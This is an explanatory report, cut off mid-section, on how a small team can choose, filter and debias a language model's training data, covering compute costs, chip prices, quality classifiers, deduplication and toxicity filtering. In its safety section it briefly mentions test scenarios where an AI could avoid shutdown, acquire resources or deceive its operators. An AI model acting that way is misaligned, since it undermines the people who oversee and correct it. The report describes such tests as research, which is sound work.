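# Choosing, Filtering and Debiasing Training Data for a Language Model on a Limited Budget

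## What a training budget pays for

A large language model is a program that predicts text. Software first splits the text into tokens, each about three quarters of an English word. Given a sequence of tokens, the model assigns a probability to each token that might come next. These probabilities depend on the model's parameters, billions of numbers that start out random and that training adjusts in small steps to improve the predictions. Chatbots such as ChatGPT and Claude are language models trained further to answer people.

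Anyone building a language model must decide where to get the text, which of it to discard, how the finished model should behave, and what to do about the prejudices in the text. A university group, start-up or public body usually can't try several approaches at once, as a large laboratory can, and each decision it makes takes money, chips or text away from another.

### From web page to assistant

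Most of the text comes from the web, usually through Common Crawl, a free public archive. *A Survey on Data Selection for Language Models* (Albalak, Elazar and colleagues, 2024) puts the archive's size at around 250 billion pages, or 11 petabytes, with another 3 to 5 billion pages added each month. Builders add books, program code, scientific papers and whatever else they can get or license. Collecting this text raises the first questions of permission and bias. Bias arises because a group that writes little on the public web will hardly appear in the corpus.

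Software then extracts the readable text from each page, leaving out the HTML code and menus. Next it deletes duplicates and removes obvious junk with coarse filters. *Language Models Improve When Pretraining Data Matches Target Tasks* (2025) lists the steps in roughly that order. Its experiments start from a pool of 24 trillion tokens that has been lightly processed but still contains many near-duplicates.

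The finer filtering that people argue about comes only after this. Albalak and colleagues split any filter into a utility function, which gives each document a number, and a selection mechanism, which uses that number to decide whether to keep the document. For example, the utility function might estimate how likely a document is to be a Wikipedia article, and the selection mechanism might keep everything above 0.9. Builders filter for quality (whether a document is worth learning from) and for safety (whether it is toxic or dangerous). Mixing works the same way, except that the selection mechanism decides how many times to include each document, so one from a favoured source may go into the training data three times and one from a less favoured source once. A builder can use mixing to get more mathematics, or more text by some under-represented group, but this means repeating documents.

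In pretraining, the model learns to predict the next token across the whole corpus. This produces a base model, which can continue a text but is not yet much use as an assistant. Midtraining is a short late part of pretraining on better or more specialised data. *Alignment Pretraining* (Tice, Radmard and colleagues, 2026) is a convenient example because it gives both the training method and its cost for models of 6.9 billion parameters. The team tested whether documents about well-behaved AI make a model behave better, and took their baseline from an earlier project on removing dangerous text. Pretraining used 500 billion tokens of general web text. Midtraining added 50 billion: 25 billion from long web documents, 24 billion from a higher-quality collection called ClimbMix, and 1 billion of multiple-choice questions to familiarise the model with the test format. The team also increased how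 much text the model can take in at once, from 2,048 tokens to 16,384.

Post-training turns the base model into an assistant. Tice and colleagues began with supervised fine-tuning (SFT) on 2.15 million conversations, which gave the model example prompts and answers. They then used direct preference optimisation (DPO) on 270,000 pairs of answers, with one answer in each pair better than the other. About 150,000 of the conversations and 26,000 of the pairs dealt with safety. Most builders decide at this stage what the model refuses, how it addresses people, and whether it gives a teenager in Lagos the same help as a lawyer in Boston. They can also write the behaviour into the corpus before pretraining, add it in midtraining, or put instructions in the prompt when somebody uses the model.

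Testing is the last stage, but it also adds work to the earlier ones. Test questions that have leaked into the training data make the scores unreliable, so careful builders search the corpus for them and remove them.

### Six operations per parameter per token

Compute is the only item in a training budget with a simple formula. It is measured in FLOPs, which are single arithmetic operations. For each token it reads or writes, the model multiplies each parameter by an incoming number and adds the product to a running sum. These two operations per parameter mean that a model with N parameters needs about 2N FLOPs per token.

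Training needs this forward pass and also a backward pass, which works out how to change each parameter so as to shrink the error. For every layer of the model, the backward pass involves two calculations: how the error depends on the layer's parameters, and how it depends on the layer's inputs, which the layer before needs in its turn. *Language Models are Few-Shot Learners* (2020), OpenAI's paper on GPT-3, reckons that each of the two takes about as much work as the forward pass. That adds 4N to the 2N. With D for the number of training tokens:

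training compute ≈ 6 × N × D

running compute ≈ 2 × N × tokens read or written

The estimate comes from *Scaling Laws for Neural Language Models* (2020), and researchers still use it. It applies to "dense" models, which use every parameter for every token. Some newer models use only a fraction of their parameters for each token, and for those N should count only the active parameters.

For the example, the total is 6 × 6.9 billion × 550 billion, or about 2.3 × 10²² FLOPs. Pretraining uses ten elevenths of that. The SFT stage covered about 4 billion tokens and used 1.7 × 10²⁰ FLOPs, less than one percent of the total. Reinforcement learning, which rewards the model for good answers, takes more compute per token because the model has to write the answers before it can learn from them. *Understanding Reasoning from Pretraining to Post-Training* (2026) counts 2N for the forward pass that writes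 the text, 2N for a reference copy of the model that scores it, and 6N for a full training step, or 10N per token. The method also needs several answers to each prompt.

The rule leaves out attention, the operation that relates each token to the ones before it. Attention takes more compute per token as the text gets longer. *Scaling Laws for Neural Language Models* gives a formula for the fraction it adds to the total, which is roughly the text length divided by twelve times the model's width (how many numbers the model uses to represent a token). At a width of 4,096, which is usual for a model of this size, attention adds 4% at 2,048 tokens and a third at 16,384. Only midtraining used the longer texts, so the example's true total is perhaps 7% higher. *ScAn-Bench* (2026), a benchmark for methods that forecast large training runs from small ones, counts attention at twice that rate, which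 would make the increase 14%. Both corrections are small compared with the uncertainty about prices.

### The bill in dollars

Tice and colleagues report that each run took about 20,000 chip-hours on Nvidia H100 data-centre chips. That works out at about 320 trillion operations per second per chip. A cluster of 64 chips would finish a run in about 13 days.

The hourly price of a chip depends on who rents it and for how long. Nebius, a Dutch company that rents out chips, charges $4.50 an hour for an H100 with no commitment, according to its price list, *AI Cloud pricing*. It raised its rates for selected Nvidia chips by 17% to 21% on 1 October 2026, its second increase in three months, according to *Nebius hikes AI cloud prices again as demand for computing power soars*, a Reuters story published by KSL. Customers who sign for a year pay much less. SemiAnalysis' *The Great GPU Shortage* (2026)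 puts one-year contracts at $1.70 an hour in October 2025 and $2.35 in March 2026, when half the providers surveyed had no cluster of 64 chips to offer. EconoTimes' *H100 Rental Measures Diverge, With Transactions at $2.74 an Hour* (2026) compares an index of completed rentals, which gives more weight to large customers, with the median of 36 advertised rates.

| Kind of price | Per H100 hour | 20,000 hours |
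|---|---|---|
| One-year contract, October 2025 (SemiAnalysis) | $1.70 | $34,000 |
| One-year contract, March 2026 (SemiAnalysis) | $2.35 | $47,000 |
| Completed rentals, October 2026 (EconoTimes) | $2.74 | $54,800 |
| Median advertised rate, October 2026 (EconoTimes) | $3.53 | $70,600 |
| List price without commitment (Nebius) | $4.50 | $90,000 |

A small team that wants one run and no contract will pay close to the list price, so $90,000 is the fairest single figure. The price could rise or fall from here. The Information's *Nvidia Chip Demand Tested by Unsold Servers, Falling Rental Rates* describes a surplus.

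The $90,000 covers one training run, provided it works the first time. Choosing the data takes more runs, although these can be small. At the same price per operation, a pilot model of 10¹⁹ FLOPs costs about $40 and one of 10²² FLOPs about $40,000. *Language Models Improve When Pretraining Data Matches Target Tasks* compares its selection methods using more than 500 models between those two sizes, which few teams on a limited budget could repeat.

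### What else runs short

Text runs short sooner than the size of the web suggests. If a builder keeps the best tenth of the 24-trillion-token pool, 2.4 trillion tokens remain, over four times what the example needs. But keeping only the best 2% leaves 480 billion, fewer than the 550 billion in the plan, even before removing near-duplicates. The builder must then find more text, train for less time, or repeat some of what is left. Tice and colleagues had a mild form of this problem when they removed text about AI from one of their corpora. Their blocklist flagged 9.3% of the pretraining data, and they replaced it by resampling from the rest, so 453.5 billion of the 500 billion tokens were unique.

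Filtering also takes compute, by the same 2N rule as any other use of a model. Running a quality judge of 1 billion parameters over the whole pool once would take 4.8 × 10²² FLOPs, twice the compute needed to train the example. Builders therefore often use a large model to judge a small sample, then train a classifier that needs very little compute to predict its judgments on the rest. *Language Models Improve When Pretraining Data Matches Target Tasks* does this, using a larger model for 10 million documents, less than 0.1% of the pool, and a simple word-based classifier for the rest.

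Spending on people and rights is harder to put into a formula. Publishers may charge for licences. If the builder can't find a suitable free collection of example answers and preference pairs, annotators must write them or a model must generate them for somebody to check. Post-training may therefore take well over one percent of the money, even though it takes under one percent of the compute. Tice and colleagues avoided most of this expense by using the open post-training data of another project, OLMo 3.

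Staff time is perhaps the scarcest resource for a small group. Staff have to write the extraction code, read samples of what the filters discard, and run the tests. Albalak and colleagues observe that few organisations can afford extensive research on data selection and that many of those keep their methods private, so everyone else has to rediscover them.

Finally, a model also takes compute whenever people use it. The example model needs about 14 billion FLOPs for each token it reads or writes. Training took 6N FLOPs per token and use takes 2N, so use overtakes training in total compute after three times the 550 billion training tokens, or 1.65 trillion. A popular service reaches that volume, but a research model that a few dozen people try out never will, so its builder doesn't need to worry about the compute for use.

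### Tokens per parameter

The same 2.3 × 10²² FLOPs could have trained a bigger model on less text, or a smaller one on more. *Resolving Discrepancies in Compute-Optimal Scaling of Language Models* (2024) frames the choice as finding the parameter count N and token count D that minimise prediction error for a fixed compute budget, C = 6ND. The best-known answer comes from Hoffmann and colleagues at DeepMind, who concluded in 2022 that N and D should grow in proportion, at about 20 tokens per parameter. Their model, Chinchilla, had 70 billion parameters and was trained on 1.4 trillion tokens.

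With D = 20N, the compute is 120N². Solving for the example's budget gives a model with 13.8 billion parameters, trained on 275 billion tokens. The actual model has half as many parameters and twice as many tokens, about 80 per parameter. If the rule is right, the larger model would predict text somewhat better for the same training budget, but it would cost twice as much to run and need twice the memory. Builders who expect many users therefore accept less efficient training in exchange for a smaller model, and some go far beyond 20 tokens per parameter. Meta trained the 8-billion-parameter version of Llama 3, released in 2024, on about 15 trillion tokens, nearly 1,900 per parameter.

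Under the rule, training a model with 6.9 billion parameters would have stopped at 138 billion tokens, for a quarter of the money. Training beyond that point improves the model while keeping it cheap to run, but uses more text. The experiments in *Resolving Discrepancies in Compute-Optimal Scaling of Language Models* use essentially no repeated data. A builder who trains on 80 tokens per parameter with a very strict filter may have to repeat some.

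### What people mean by "bias" and "safety"

Debiasing a model can mean addressing any of three things: representation, association or treatment. Representation is which groups appear in the training data and who describes them. For instance, a corpus might have very little by Roma writers but a fair amount about them by others. Association is what the model links with a group, such as nursing with women. Treatment is whether two users who differ only in dialect, name or religion get equally good answers.

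Representation, associations and treatment don't always improve together. Adding hostile text about a group improves its representation but worsens the model's associations with it. A model may also link a surname with a religion and still treat everyone with that surname well. Sources, filters and mixing directly determine representation. Associations form mostly in pretraining, from the text that remains. Treatment is what users experience, and builders usually work on it in post-training or through the prompt. Success on one of the three is therefore weak evidence about the other two.

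"Safety" is similarly ambiguous. It can refer to what a model knows, such as how to grow a dangerous pathogen, or to what it is inclined to do, such as deceive its operators. Tice and colleagues test inclination, with 4,174 short scenarios that each offer two actions. The bad action would always serve many different goals, such as avoiding shutdown or acquiring resources. Choosing well takes no expert skill, so a model could pass every scenario and still know how to make a nerve agent.

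Some common tests don't separate what a model knows from what it is inclined to do. The attack success rate, the share of harmful requests that a model complies with, can be low because the model refuses or because it doesn't know enough to give a useful answer. The difference matters for spending decisions because deleting text from the corpus can limit what a model knows, while example answers mostly shape its inclinations.

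### Four views on how to spend it

- Filter strictly for quality, because a model learns more from each unit of compute when the text is good, and compute is what a small builder lacks.
- Keep the data broad and correct the model afterwards, because strict filters discard knowledge and voices that later training can't easily restore, while correction takes little compute.
- Write the wanted behaviour into the pretraining data, because habits that a model acquires early may survive everything that post-training does to it.
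- Choose sources by permission first and accept a smaller pool, because no later stage can make up for text that the builder had no right to use.

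## The case for strict quality filtering

The case for strict filtering starts from a shortage of compute. For *DataComp-LM*, Li, Fang and colleagues (2024) extracted 240 trillion tokens from pages Common Crawl gathered before 2023. The example model will train on 550 billion, or about one in 440. Its builder will leave out more than 99.7% of that text with or without filtering, and can only decide whether to choose the text they keep at random or by quality.

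At this size, training takes about 41 billion operations per token, whether the token comes from a cookie notice or a chemistry lecture. People who favour strict filters conclude that every token of poor text takes the place of a token of good text, and that sorting the pages first is the cheapest way to get a better model. Selecting better text from the same pool adds only the cost of sorting, while a bigger model or a longer run makes the training itself more expensive.

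There is some dispute about how filtering helps. In *Advancement or Acceleration?*, Wang, Zhang and colleagues (2026) distinguish advancement, where curation raises the limit of what a model can reach, from acceleration, where the model reaches the same level with less data. They find that when the uncurated text already matches what the builder wants from the model, curation can speed up learning but cannot raise that limit. A builder can check for this match before paying for a filter by training a model on the uncurated pool and comparing its error on that text with its error on examples of the target task. The distinction matters less on a small budget, because the money usually runs out long before the model stops improving.

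### From raw pages to a ranked pool

Even text extraction, the first step, affects the finished model. Li and colleagues compared three sources of text by training models of 1.4 billion parameters. They scored each model on CORE, an average over 22 tests on which random guessing gives 0 and perfect answers give 100. The model trained on Common Crawl's ready-made text scored 20.7, and those trained on text from two specialised extraction programs scored 24.1 and 24.5. The team chose the program with the slightly lower score because it ran eight times faster than the other. *Beyond a Single Extractor* (2026) reports that running several extractors on the same pages recovers substantially more text.

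Next, a small classifier predicts each page's language, and a builder who wants English text keeps the pages classified as English with enough confidence. In NVIDIA's *Nemotron-CC Data Curation*, a public recipe, all the steps so far run on ordinary processors.

Hand-written rules then remove obvious junk. Many come from DeepMind's 2021 work on its Gopher model. The stop-word rule drops a page unless it contains at least two of eight very common words, such as "the", "of" and "that", which gets rid of keyword lists and product codes. Repetition rules drop a page when too many of its lines or phrases recur. Other rules check the average word length, or the share of lines that end in an ellipsis, which is high on pages full of article teasers.

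FineWeb, a public corpus of 15 trillion tokens that Hugging Face released in 2024, combines the Gopher rules with those of C4, an older Google corpus, and adds some of its own. *Anti-AI in the Wild* (2026) lists the steps and reports that, of the pages that passed the language check, 33.2% got through FineWeb's pipeline and 46.8% got through C4's. Such crude rules also remove good pages. NVIDIA's *Nemotron-CC* (2024) reports that turning them off for high-quality pages yielded more text without hurting accuracy.

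Deduplication removes pages that differ only in a date or a menu. The usual method is MinHash. Godey, Antoun and colleagues (2025), in *Gaperon*, used it for a set of French-English models at Inria, the French computing institute. The software cuts each page into overlapping runs of 13 words and applies 128 hash functions, which turn every run into an arbitrary number. It keeps the smallest number under each function. For any one function, the chance that two pages have the same smallest number equals s, the share of their distinct runs that they have in common. The software divides the 128 numbers into 16 groups of 8 and treats two pages as duplicates if any whole group matches. The chance of catching a pair is therefore

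1 − (1 − s⁸)¹⁶

This is about 95% for pages that share 80% of their runs, and 6% for pages that share half. Deduplication reduced the team's French corpus from 3.5 trillion tokens to 822 billion.

A learned classifier then does the strict filtering on the remaining pages. In Li and colleagues' pipeline, 19.9% of the original pages remained after the language check and the rules, and 13.7% remained after deduplication. The classifier kept about a tenth of the deduplicated pages, or 1.4% of the original pages.

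### DCLM-Baseline and FineWeb-Edu

That pipeline produced the DCLM-Baseline dataset. Its classifier uses fastText, a program that gives each word and each pair of neighbouring words a list of numbers, averages the lists over a page, and converts the average into a probability. Li and colleagues trained it to distinguish good examples from ordinary web pages. The good examples were answers from "Explain Like I'm Five", a Reddit forum for simple explanations, and text from OpenHermes 2.5, a collection of mostly AI-written instructions and answers. The classifier therefore rates a page as good when it reads like a helpful answer to a question.

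The team tried seven such filters on models of 1.4 billion parameters. With only the rules and deduplication, the CORE score was 27.5. Keeping the pages that rank highest by incoming links lowered it to 26.1. Asking a language model to judge each page raised it to 28.6, and fastText gave the best result, 30.2. For models of 7 billion parameters, accuracy on MMLU, a multiple-choice test of school and professional subjects, ranged from 35% to 44% depending on the details of the filter.

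A 7-billion-parameter model trained on 280 billion tokens of DCLM-Baseline also beat Meta's Llama 2 of the same size by 5 points on MMLU, with a seventh of the compute. This is weaker evidence for filtering than the comparison of filters, which held everything else fixed, because Llama 2 differed in other ways.

In FineWeb-Edu, also from 2024, "good" means educational. Hugging Face used Llama 3 70B to grade several hundred thousand FineWeb pages from 0 to 5 for their value in teaching schoolchildren. The company then trained a small classifier to predict the grades and kept the pages with a predicted grade of 3 or more. That left 1.3 trillion of FineWeb's 15 trillion tokens, or about 9%.

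A small builder can test filters in the same way. Li and colleagues compared ten datasets by training models with 412 million parameters, each of which took 26 H100 hours, or about $117 at the list price. The scores had a correlation of 0.885 with those of models with 6.9 billion parameters, the size of the example. The correlation isn't perfect, but a test at this scale will usually expose a bad filter.

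### Ranking pages by their likeness to test questions

Both filters started from somebody's idea of good text, which the builders refined by checking how models scored on standard benchmarks. *Language Models Improve When Pretraining Data Matches Target Tasks* describes a more direct method, benchmark-targeted ranking (BETR), which selects pages for their similarity to the benchmarks themselves. Most benchmarks come with practice questions that are separate from the test questions, and BETR uses only the practice questions.

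1. Sample 10 million pages from the pool and collect more than 14,000 practice questions, with equal numbers from each of ten benchmarks. An embedding model turns every page and question into a list of numbers, and texts with similar content get similar lists.
2. For each question, rank all 10 million pages by similarity. A page's score is the best rank it gets from any question.
3. Train a fastText classifier to tell the top 10% of the sampled pages from the other 90%.
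4. Run this classifier over the whole pool and keep the highest-scoring pages, up to 10% of the tokens.

Scoring pages by their best rank favors a page that is very close to one question over one that is somewhat close to many. To reach the top tenth, a page has to be among the 200 or so nearest to some question. In trials with 7-billion-parameter models, scoring by best rank gave an average of 62.2% on the ten benchmarks, compared with 58.2% for average closeness.

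A language model with 302 million parameters predicted the top tenth with 82% accuracy, compared with 75% for fastText, but the text fastText selected trained a slightly better model. The team can't explain why. As a shortcut, the team also trained fastText directly to distinguish benchmark questions from web pages. That classifier was 99.5% accurate but selected worse text, presumably because the task is so easy that the classifier learns nothing about which web pages are useful.

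To measure the gain, the team trained 53 of its 500-odd models on each dataset. It fitted curves that predict test accuracy from model size and training tokens, then used them to estimate how much compute each dataset needs for the same score. BETR needed 2.1 times less compute than DCLM-Baseline and 4.7 times less than unfiltered data. The 2.1 figure lies between the results for two pools of web text, 1.8 for one and 2.5 for the other. The unfiltered data had already been lightly processed, so the multiplier over raw web pages would be larger.

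Suppose the example's builder trains on BETR data for $90,000. Matching the result with other data would then cost roughly this much:

| Training data | Compute for the same score | Price |
|---|---|---|
| BETR's top 10% | 2.3 × 10²² FLOPs | $90,000 |
| DCLM-Baseline | 4.8 × 10²² FLOPs | $189,000 |
| Unfiltered | 1.1 × 10²³ FLOPs | $423,000 |

Equally, a builder who would be content with what unfiltered data gives for $90,000 could get there for about $19,000.

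These estimates are extrapolations. The example's budget is a little over twice the 10²² FLOPs at the top of the tested range, and the multipliers assume the most efficient balance of parameters and tokens, whereas the example trains a small model on a lot of text. One check suggests that the advantage holds despite both differences. The team trained 7-billion-parameter models on 1.4 trillion tokens, or 6 × 10²² FLOPs, and got averages of 66.5% with BETR, 64.8% with DCLM-Baseline and 63.3% without a filter. These gaps are small next to a multiplier of 4.7 because accuracy rises slowly with compute, so gaining even a few points without better filtering takes much more compute.

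The gain also depends heavily on the task. On one pool, the multiplier over unfiltered data was 10.4 for ARC-Easy, a set of school science questions, and 1.8 for Winogrande, which tests whether a model can work out what a pronoun refers to. The team suggests that filtering helps most when the useful information is concentrated in particular documents, as science facts are, rather than spread across nearly everything people write, like grammar and common sense. All the experiments used English text, and none tested whether the advantage lasts through post-training.

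### Quality for what?

Critics object that "quality" in these filters only means resemblance to something the builder has chosen, such as forum answers, school material or exam questions. BETR's own results support them. The team ran three filters on the same pool: BETR aimed at the ten benchmarks, BETR with other targets, and DCLM-Baseline's filter. Only 19% of the pages in their top tenths were common to all three. If quality were a single property, good filters should agree more than that.

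Selecting data for a narrow target also makes the model worse at other tasks. When the team aimed BETR at PIQA alone, a test of physical common sense, the model scored 27.0% on MMLU, where guessing gives 25%. Aiming at MMLU gave 53.0%. Targeting all ten benchmarks together avoided such extremes, but the larger BETR model still did worse than DCLM-Baseline on 39 benchmarks that the team hadn't targeted. It averaged 44.2 to DCLM-Baseline's 46.3, although it had scored higher on the ten targeted benchmarks.

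To address this, the team ran BETR with the 39 other benchmarks as targets and tested the result on the original ten. With one data pool, the model averaged 65.0%, against 64.8% for DCLM-Baseline. With the other, it averaged 66.6% against 65.9%. Going from one target benchmark to five brought little improvement, but adding more after that helped steadily. Broad targeting therefore produces a broadly capable model, but it loses most of the lead over DCLM-Baseline, which suggests that much of the 2.1 multiplier comes from knowing the tests in advance. A builder who wants a good model for Portuguese tax questions can write a few hundred such questions and use them as targets, but a builder who has no specific use in mind should expect a smaller gain.

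Filters can also raise test scores by accident. Godey and colleagues found that quality classifiers tend to score web pages with leaked test questions very highly, so a strict filter concentrates them. They found 24% of MMLU's questions word for word in the training data of OLMo 2, an open model whose corpus included DCLM text, and 1% in the data of its predecessor. OLMo 2 did 6.2 points better on the matching questions than on the rest. But one of the team's own models showed the same gap, and most others they tested showed a similar one, so the matching questions may be easier. For BETR, removing text that overlapped with the tests changed the average score by only 0.2 points.

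Godey and colleagues filtered for accurate, clear and well-organised writing instead of educational value. Their models wrote better continuations than comparable models, as judged by a language model, but scored poorly on benchmarks. The team lists other possible causes, including its training code and the late stages of training. Still, a builder who wants good prose may well choose the wrong filter by relying on multiple-choice scores.

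### Paying more for better text

DCLM-Baseline's classifier learned from two ready-made collections. Labelling pages with a large model takes more compute, but it lets a builder specify what counts as good. Godey and colleagues used Llama 3.1 70B to rate 500,000 pages as low, medium or high on six criteria, then trained a small classifier on the ratings. Running the classifier over 6.5 billion English pages took about 2,800 GPU hours on AMD chips. That is a seventh of the 20,000 hours that training takes, and the builder only has to do it once. The top tenth came to 651 billion tokens, just enough for the example.

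AI agents can now also search for the selection rule. In *AutoData*, Meng, Srikanth and colleagues (2026) gave agents a set of measurements for each page, such as its topic, its length and how well a small model predicted its text. An agent wrote a selection program, trained four tiny models on the pages the program picked, and revised the program based on their scores. A search of 200 programs takes about 130 H100 hours, or $600, plus the cost of running the agent.

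The pool was ClimbMix, the curated collection that supplied some of the example's midtraining text. For models of 1.3 billion parameters, training on random pages gave a CORE score of 26.1. The best program, which drew half its pages at random, raised the score to 27.3, a difference about the size of the variation between runs. DCLM's classifier, adapted to the same pool, lowered it to 24.7. ClimbMix was already filtered for quality, so a second strict filter mostly removed variety.

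Other builders no longer use a single quality cutoff. *Curating 25 Trillion Tokens for LLM Pretraining* (Held, 2026) describes how the open project Marin sorts its text into 200 groups, by 40 topics and five levels of quality. The team ran just over 1,000 small training experiments with different weights on these groups, then fitted a regression that predicts test scores from the weights. The team keeps some low-quality text because it expects users to give the model plenty of messy writing.

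A builder who is short of good text can also have a model rewrite weak pages. Su, Kong and colleagues point out in *Nemotron-CC* that FineWeb-Edu and DCLM-Baseline discard 90% of their data, which leaves too little for very long training runs. They combined several classifiers, so that a page rejected by one could be accepted by another, and had a model rephrase much of the text. About 1.9 trillion of their dataset's 6.3 trillion tokens are synthetic. *Youtu-VL 2.0* (2026) rewrites rejected pages that are noisy but still contain something useful, and separately recovers obscure ones because they tend to contain rare facts.

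Rewriting is expensive for a small team. A model with 4 billion parameters needs about 8.8 × 10²¹ FLOPs to read and rewrite 550 billion tokens, which is nearly 40% of the example's training compute. At the same price per operation as training, that adds $35,000, and probably more because chips usually generate text less efficiently than they train on it. Even Datology AI, which sells data curation, warns that good synthetic text is hard to make and can be extremely costly.

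Rewritten text is also harder to filter afterwards. Jiao and Xiong (2026), in *Effective Synthetic Data Curation Requires Group-Level Signals*, found that rewritten pages vary less than ordinary web pages, so scores for individual pages are little help in deciding which ones to keep. They built sets of pages with nearly identical average scores but different mixtures of content, and measured how much each set helped a 400-million-parameter model. Choosing whole sets by this measure improved the model's free-form answers by 16.9% over its starting point, compared with 6.3% when choosing by the scores of individual pages. Multiple-choice tests alone would not have shown this difference, because the methods did about equally well on them.

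The newest approach has a language model extract and filter the text together. Liang (2026), in *Generative Curation Yields Bigger and Better Data for Pretraining LLMs*, gives a model the raw HTML and a written description of useful training data, and the model either turns the page into clean text or discards it. From the same pool of Common Crawl pages, this method produced 13.5 times as many tokens as DCLM's pipeline and 1.3 times as many as Nemotron-CC's. Models trained on this data, with up to 2.9 billion parameters, also predicted the evaluation text better, improving bits per byte (the average number of bits needed to encode each byte of text) by up to 12.9%.

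This is a problem for the strictest version of the view. DCLM's pipeline evidently discarded a lot of usable text, some of it perhaps because of poor extraction. The basic argument still holds because the new method is also a quality filter, but keeping very little text may be a poor substitute for extracting it properly.

Running a large model over the whole web is too expensive for a small budget, so Liang trained a chain of three small models to imitate it. They agree with the large model on 94.6% of decisions about what to keep, and models trained on their selections were better still. The chain produced Atlantic-CC, a dataset of 17.1 trillion tokens, and the code and models for reproducing it are public. The largest model in the chain has 68 million parameters, so even if it processed ten tokens for each one it kept, it would add only about 3% to the example's training compute.

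Using a model just to extract the text can cost far more, depending on the model. In *Pulpie*, Minhas and Nigam (2026) estimate that cleaning a billion pages costs $7,900 with their own company's extractor and $159,000 with a leading competitor's.

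## The case for keeping the data broad and correcting behaviour afterwards

Most tests that favour strict filters measure base models, which hardly anyone uses directly. Those who prefer broad data judge each choice by its effect on the finished assistant, where some choices that make the base model look worse are harmless or even useful.

Advocates of broad data also point out that wrongly leaving text out of pretraining costs far more to reverse than a mistake in post-training. The model misses the knowledge in that text, and adding it properly later means pretraining again, at $90,000 for the example model. A post-training mistake costs a few hundred dollars of compute to undo. A builder who is unsure about some text should therefore keep it, see how the model behaves, and spend the remaining money on changing that behaviour.

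Nobody makes this argument for cookie notices. The disputed text is abusive, obscene or odd, and a filter drops it for its tone even though it contains information about how people talk and what they know. (Unfiltered text of every kind may also do better at very high compute, but few small builders will get that far.)

### What a toxicity filter takes away

Much of the evidence goes back to *A Pretrainer's Guide to Training Data* (Longpre, Yauney and colleagues, 2023). The researchers trained 28 models of 1.5 billion parameters, changing one thing about the data each time. They measured toxicity with the Perspective API, an automatic service trained on annotated online comments, which scores from 0 to 1 how likely a text is to be profane, insulting, threatening or hostile to a group. They removed every page of the C4 corpus that scored above a chosen threshold, trained a model on the rest,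 and compared it with a model trained on all of C4.

| Pages removed from C4 | Share kept | Toxic output | Recognising toxicity | Question answering |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Score above 0.9 | 95% | −9.0% | −0.9% | −0.7% |
| Score above 0.7 | 86% | −23.8% | −1.6% | −1.2% |
| Score above 0.5 | 76% | −35.0% | −1.8% | −2.0% |
| Score above 0.3 | 61% | −52.1% | −5.2% | −2.7% |
| Only the least toxic pages | 92% | +15.6% | +1.4% | +1.7% |

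At its strictest setting, the filter halved the toxic output, and a builder making a reading aid for children might well accept the losses in the other two columns. But those losses are a problem for anyone who hopes to repair a filtered model later. Longpre and colleagues fine-tuned every model on the same labelled examples of toxic and harmless text before testing whether it could recognise toxicity. The filtered models still did worse than the others, especially on a dataset of examples written to fool classifiers. A model trained on little abusive text is therefore worse at moderating content, and perhaps also at judging its own answers.

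The question-answering column is weaker evidence. The team acknowledges that those scores may have fallen only because the filtered models had less text to learn from. The last row suggests otherwise, since removing the least toxic 8% of pages raised the scores. But the team could afford to train each model only once, so a difference of one or two percent may be chance.

High-quality text is also not necessarily less toxic. When the team filtered for quality, using a classifier that favours text resembling Wikipedia and books, the models answered questions better but produced more toxic text. Books help explain this, because in the Pile, a public collection of 22 sources, they had some of the best-written text and also the most profanity and sexual content. Leaving books out cut toxic output by 6.2%, but it also cut question-answering performance by 2.7%, although books made up only 7% of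 the data. Leaving out the Common Crawl portion reduced question-answering performance the most, by 4.8%. The models trained on all or nearly all the sources did best, and the team advises builders to include even sources that seem irrelevant to their purpose.

Longpre and colleagues recommend using pretraining to teach a model to recognise toxicity and leaving later methods to curb toxic output. Yet they also conclude that fine-tuning can reduce but not eliminate the effects of pretraining choices. In their clearest example, models pretrained on a crawl from the wrong year did worse on news, tweets and scientific papers, by about 0.4 points for each year of mismatch, even after fine-tuning on examples from the right year. This supports keeping text, because missing knowledge is hard to restore, but an unwanted habit from pretraining may be just as hard to remove. The team didn't test whether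 post-training could clean up the models that had seen more toxic text.

### Adding 4chan on purpose

Li, Chen and colleagues (2025) did test that in *When Bad Data Leads to Good Models*. Earlier research had found that alignment training leaves the parts of a model that produce toxic output in place and only bypasses them. The team reasoned that if tuning can't erase the concept of toxicity, pretraining should at least make it distinct enough to suppress cleanly.

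What "distinct" means here is geometrical. As a model reads text, each layer produces a list of numbers, its activations, which can be treated as a point in a space with many dimensions. A concept, or feature, often corresponds to a direction in that space, so that moving the point along the direction makes the text more toxic, say, or more formal. Models have more features than dimensions and must squeeze several of them into overlapping directions. The team measures how badly one feature overlaps with the rest by its entanglement:

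Eᵢ = the largest value of |vᵢ · vⱼ| over all other features j

Here vᵢ is the direction of feature i, scaled to length 1. The product is 0 for two directions at right angles and 1 for two that lie on the same line. We take the absolute value because opposite directions are as entangled as identical ones. If "rude" is the reverse of "polite", for example, the two can't change independently. An entanglement of 0.8 means that pushing the activations one unit along the feature also moves them 0.8 units along its closest neighbour, so pushing a model away from toxicity also damages something unrelated.

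Some entanglement is unavoidable. With N features in M dimensions, the most entangled feature can't score lower than

√((N − M) / ((N − 1) × M))

For three features in a plane, the largest overlap between any two, measured by absolute cosine similarity, is lowest when their lines are 60 degrees apart, where it is 0.5. But one feature can overlap little with the others while those two overlap heavily, and the team suspected that rare features tend to be the ones that overlap heavily.

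To check this, they built a toy transformer with four layers and only four dimensions. Its training data came from three artificial sources, each of which cycled through the same four symbols by its own rule. That made 12 features, for which the formula gives a minimum entanglement of 0.43. They then varied one source's share of the data and trained ten models on each mixture. When that source was scarce, its features were much more entangled than the others. As its share grew, their entanglement fell sharply towards the others' level of around 0.8.

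The full experiment used OLMo-1B, an open model with about 1 billion parameters. The clean text came from C4, and the toxic text came from 4chan, an anonymous forum known for racism and abuse. Every run used about 20 billion tokens of C4, so that no model could do worse merely for lack of clean text. The team added 4chan posts in steps of 5%, from 0% to 25%, and trained two models on each mixture from different random starting points. A run took up to 12 hours on 16 H100 chips, which costs at most $864 at the list price, so a small builder could afford to repeat the experiment.

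Before any correction, the 4chan posts had little effect on general ability. With the same number of training tokens, accuracy on MMLU rose from 31.2% with no toxic text to 32.8% with 20% toxic text, then fell to 31.4% with 25%. The average over eight other tests hardly changed. The models did become steadily better at detecting toxicity, as Longpre and colleagues would have predicted.

The team then looked for the concept inside the models. They trained a probe, a simple linear classifier, on the activations of each attention head to distinguish toxic from harmless statements about minorities. Attention heads are small units within a layer that relate tokens to one another. In the model with 25% toxic text, the probes were more accurate by about one percentage point on average. This small difference was larger among the best heads, which are the ones that matter for the next step.

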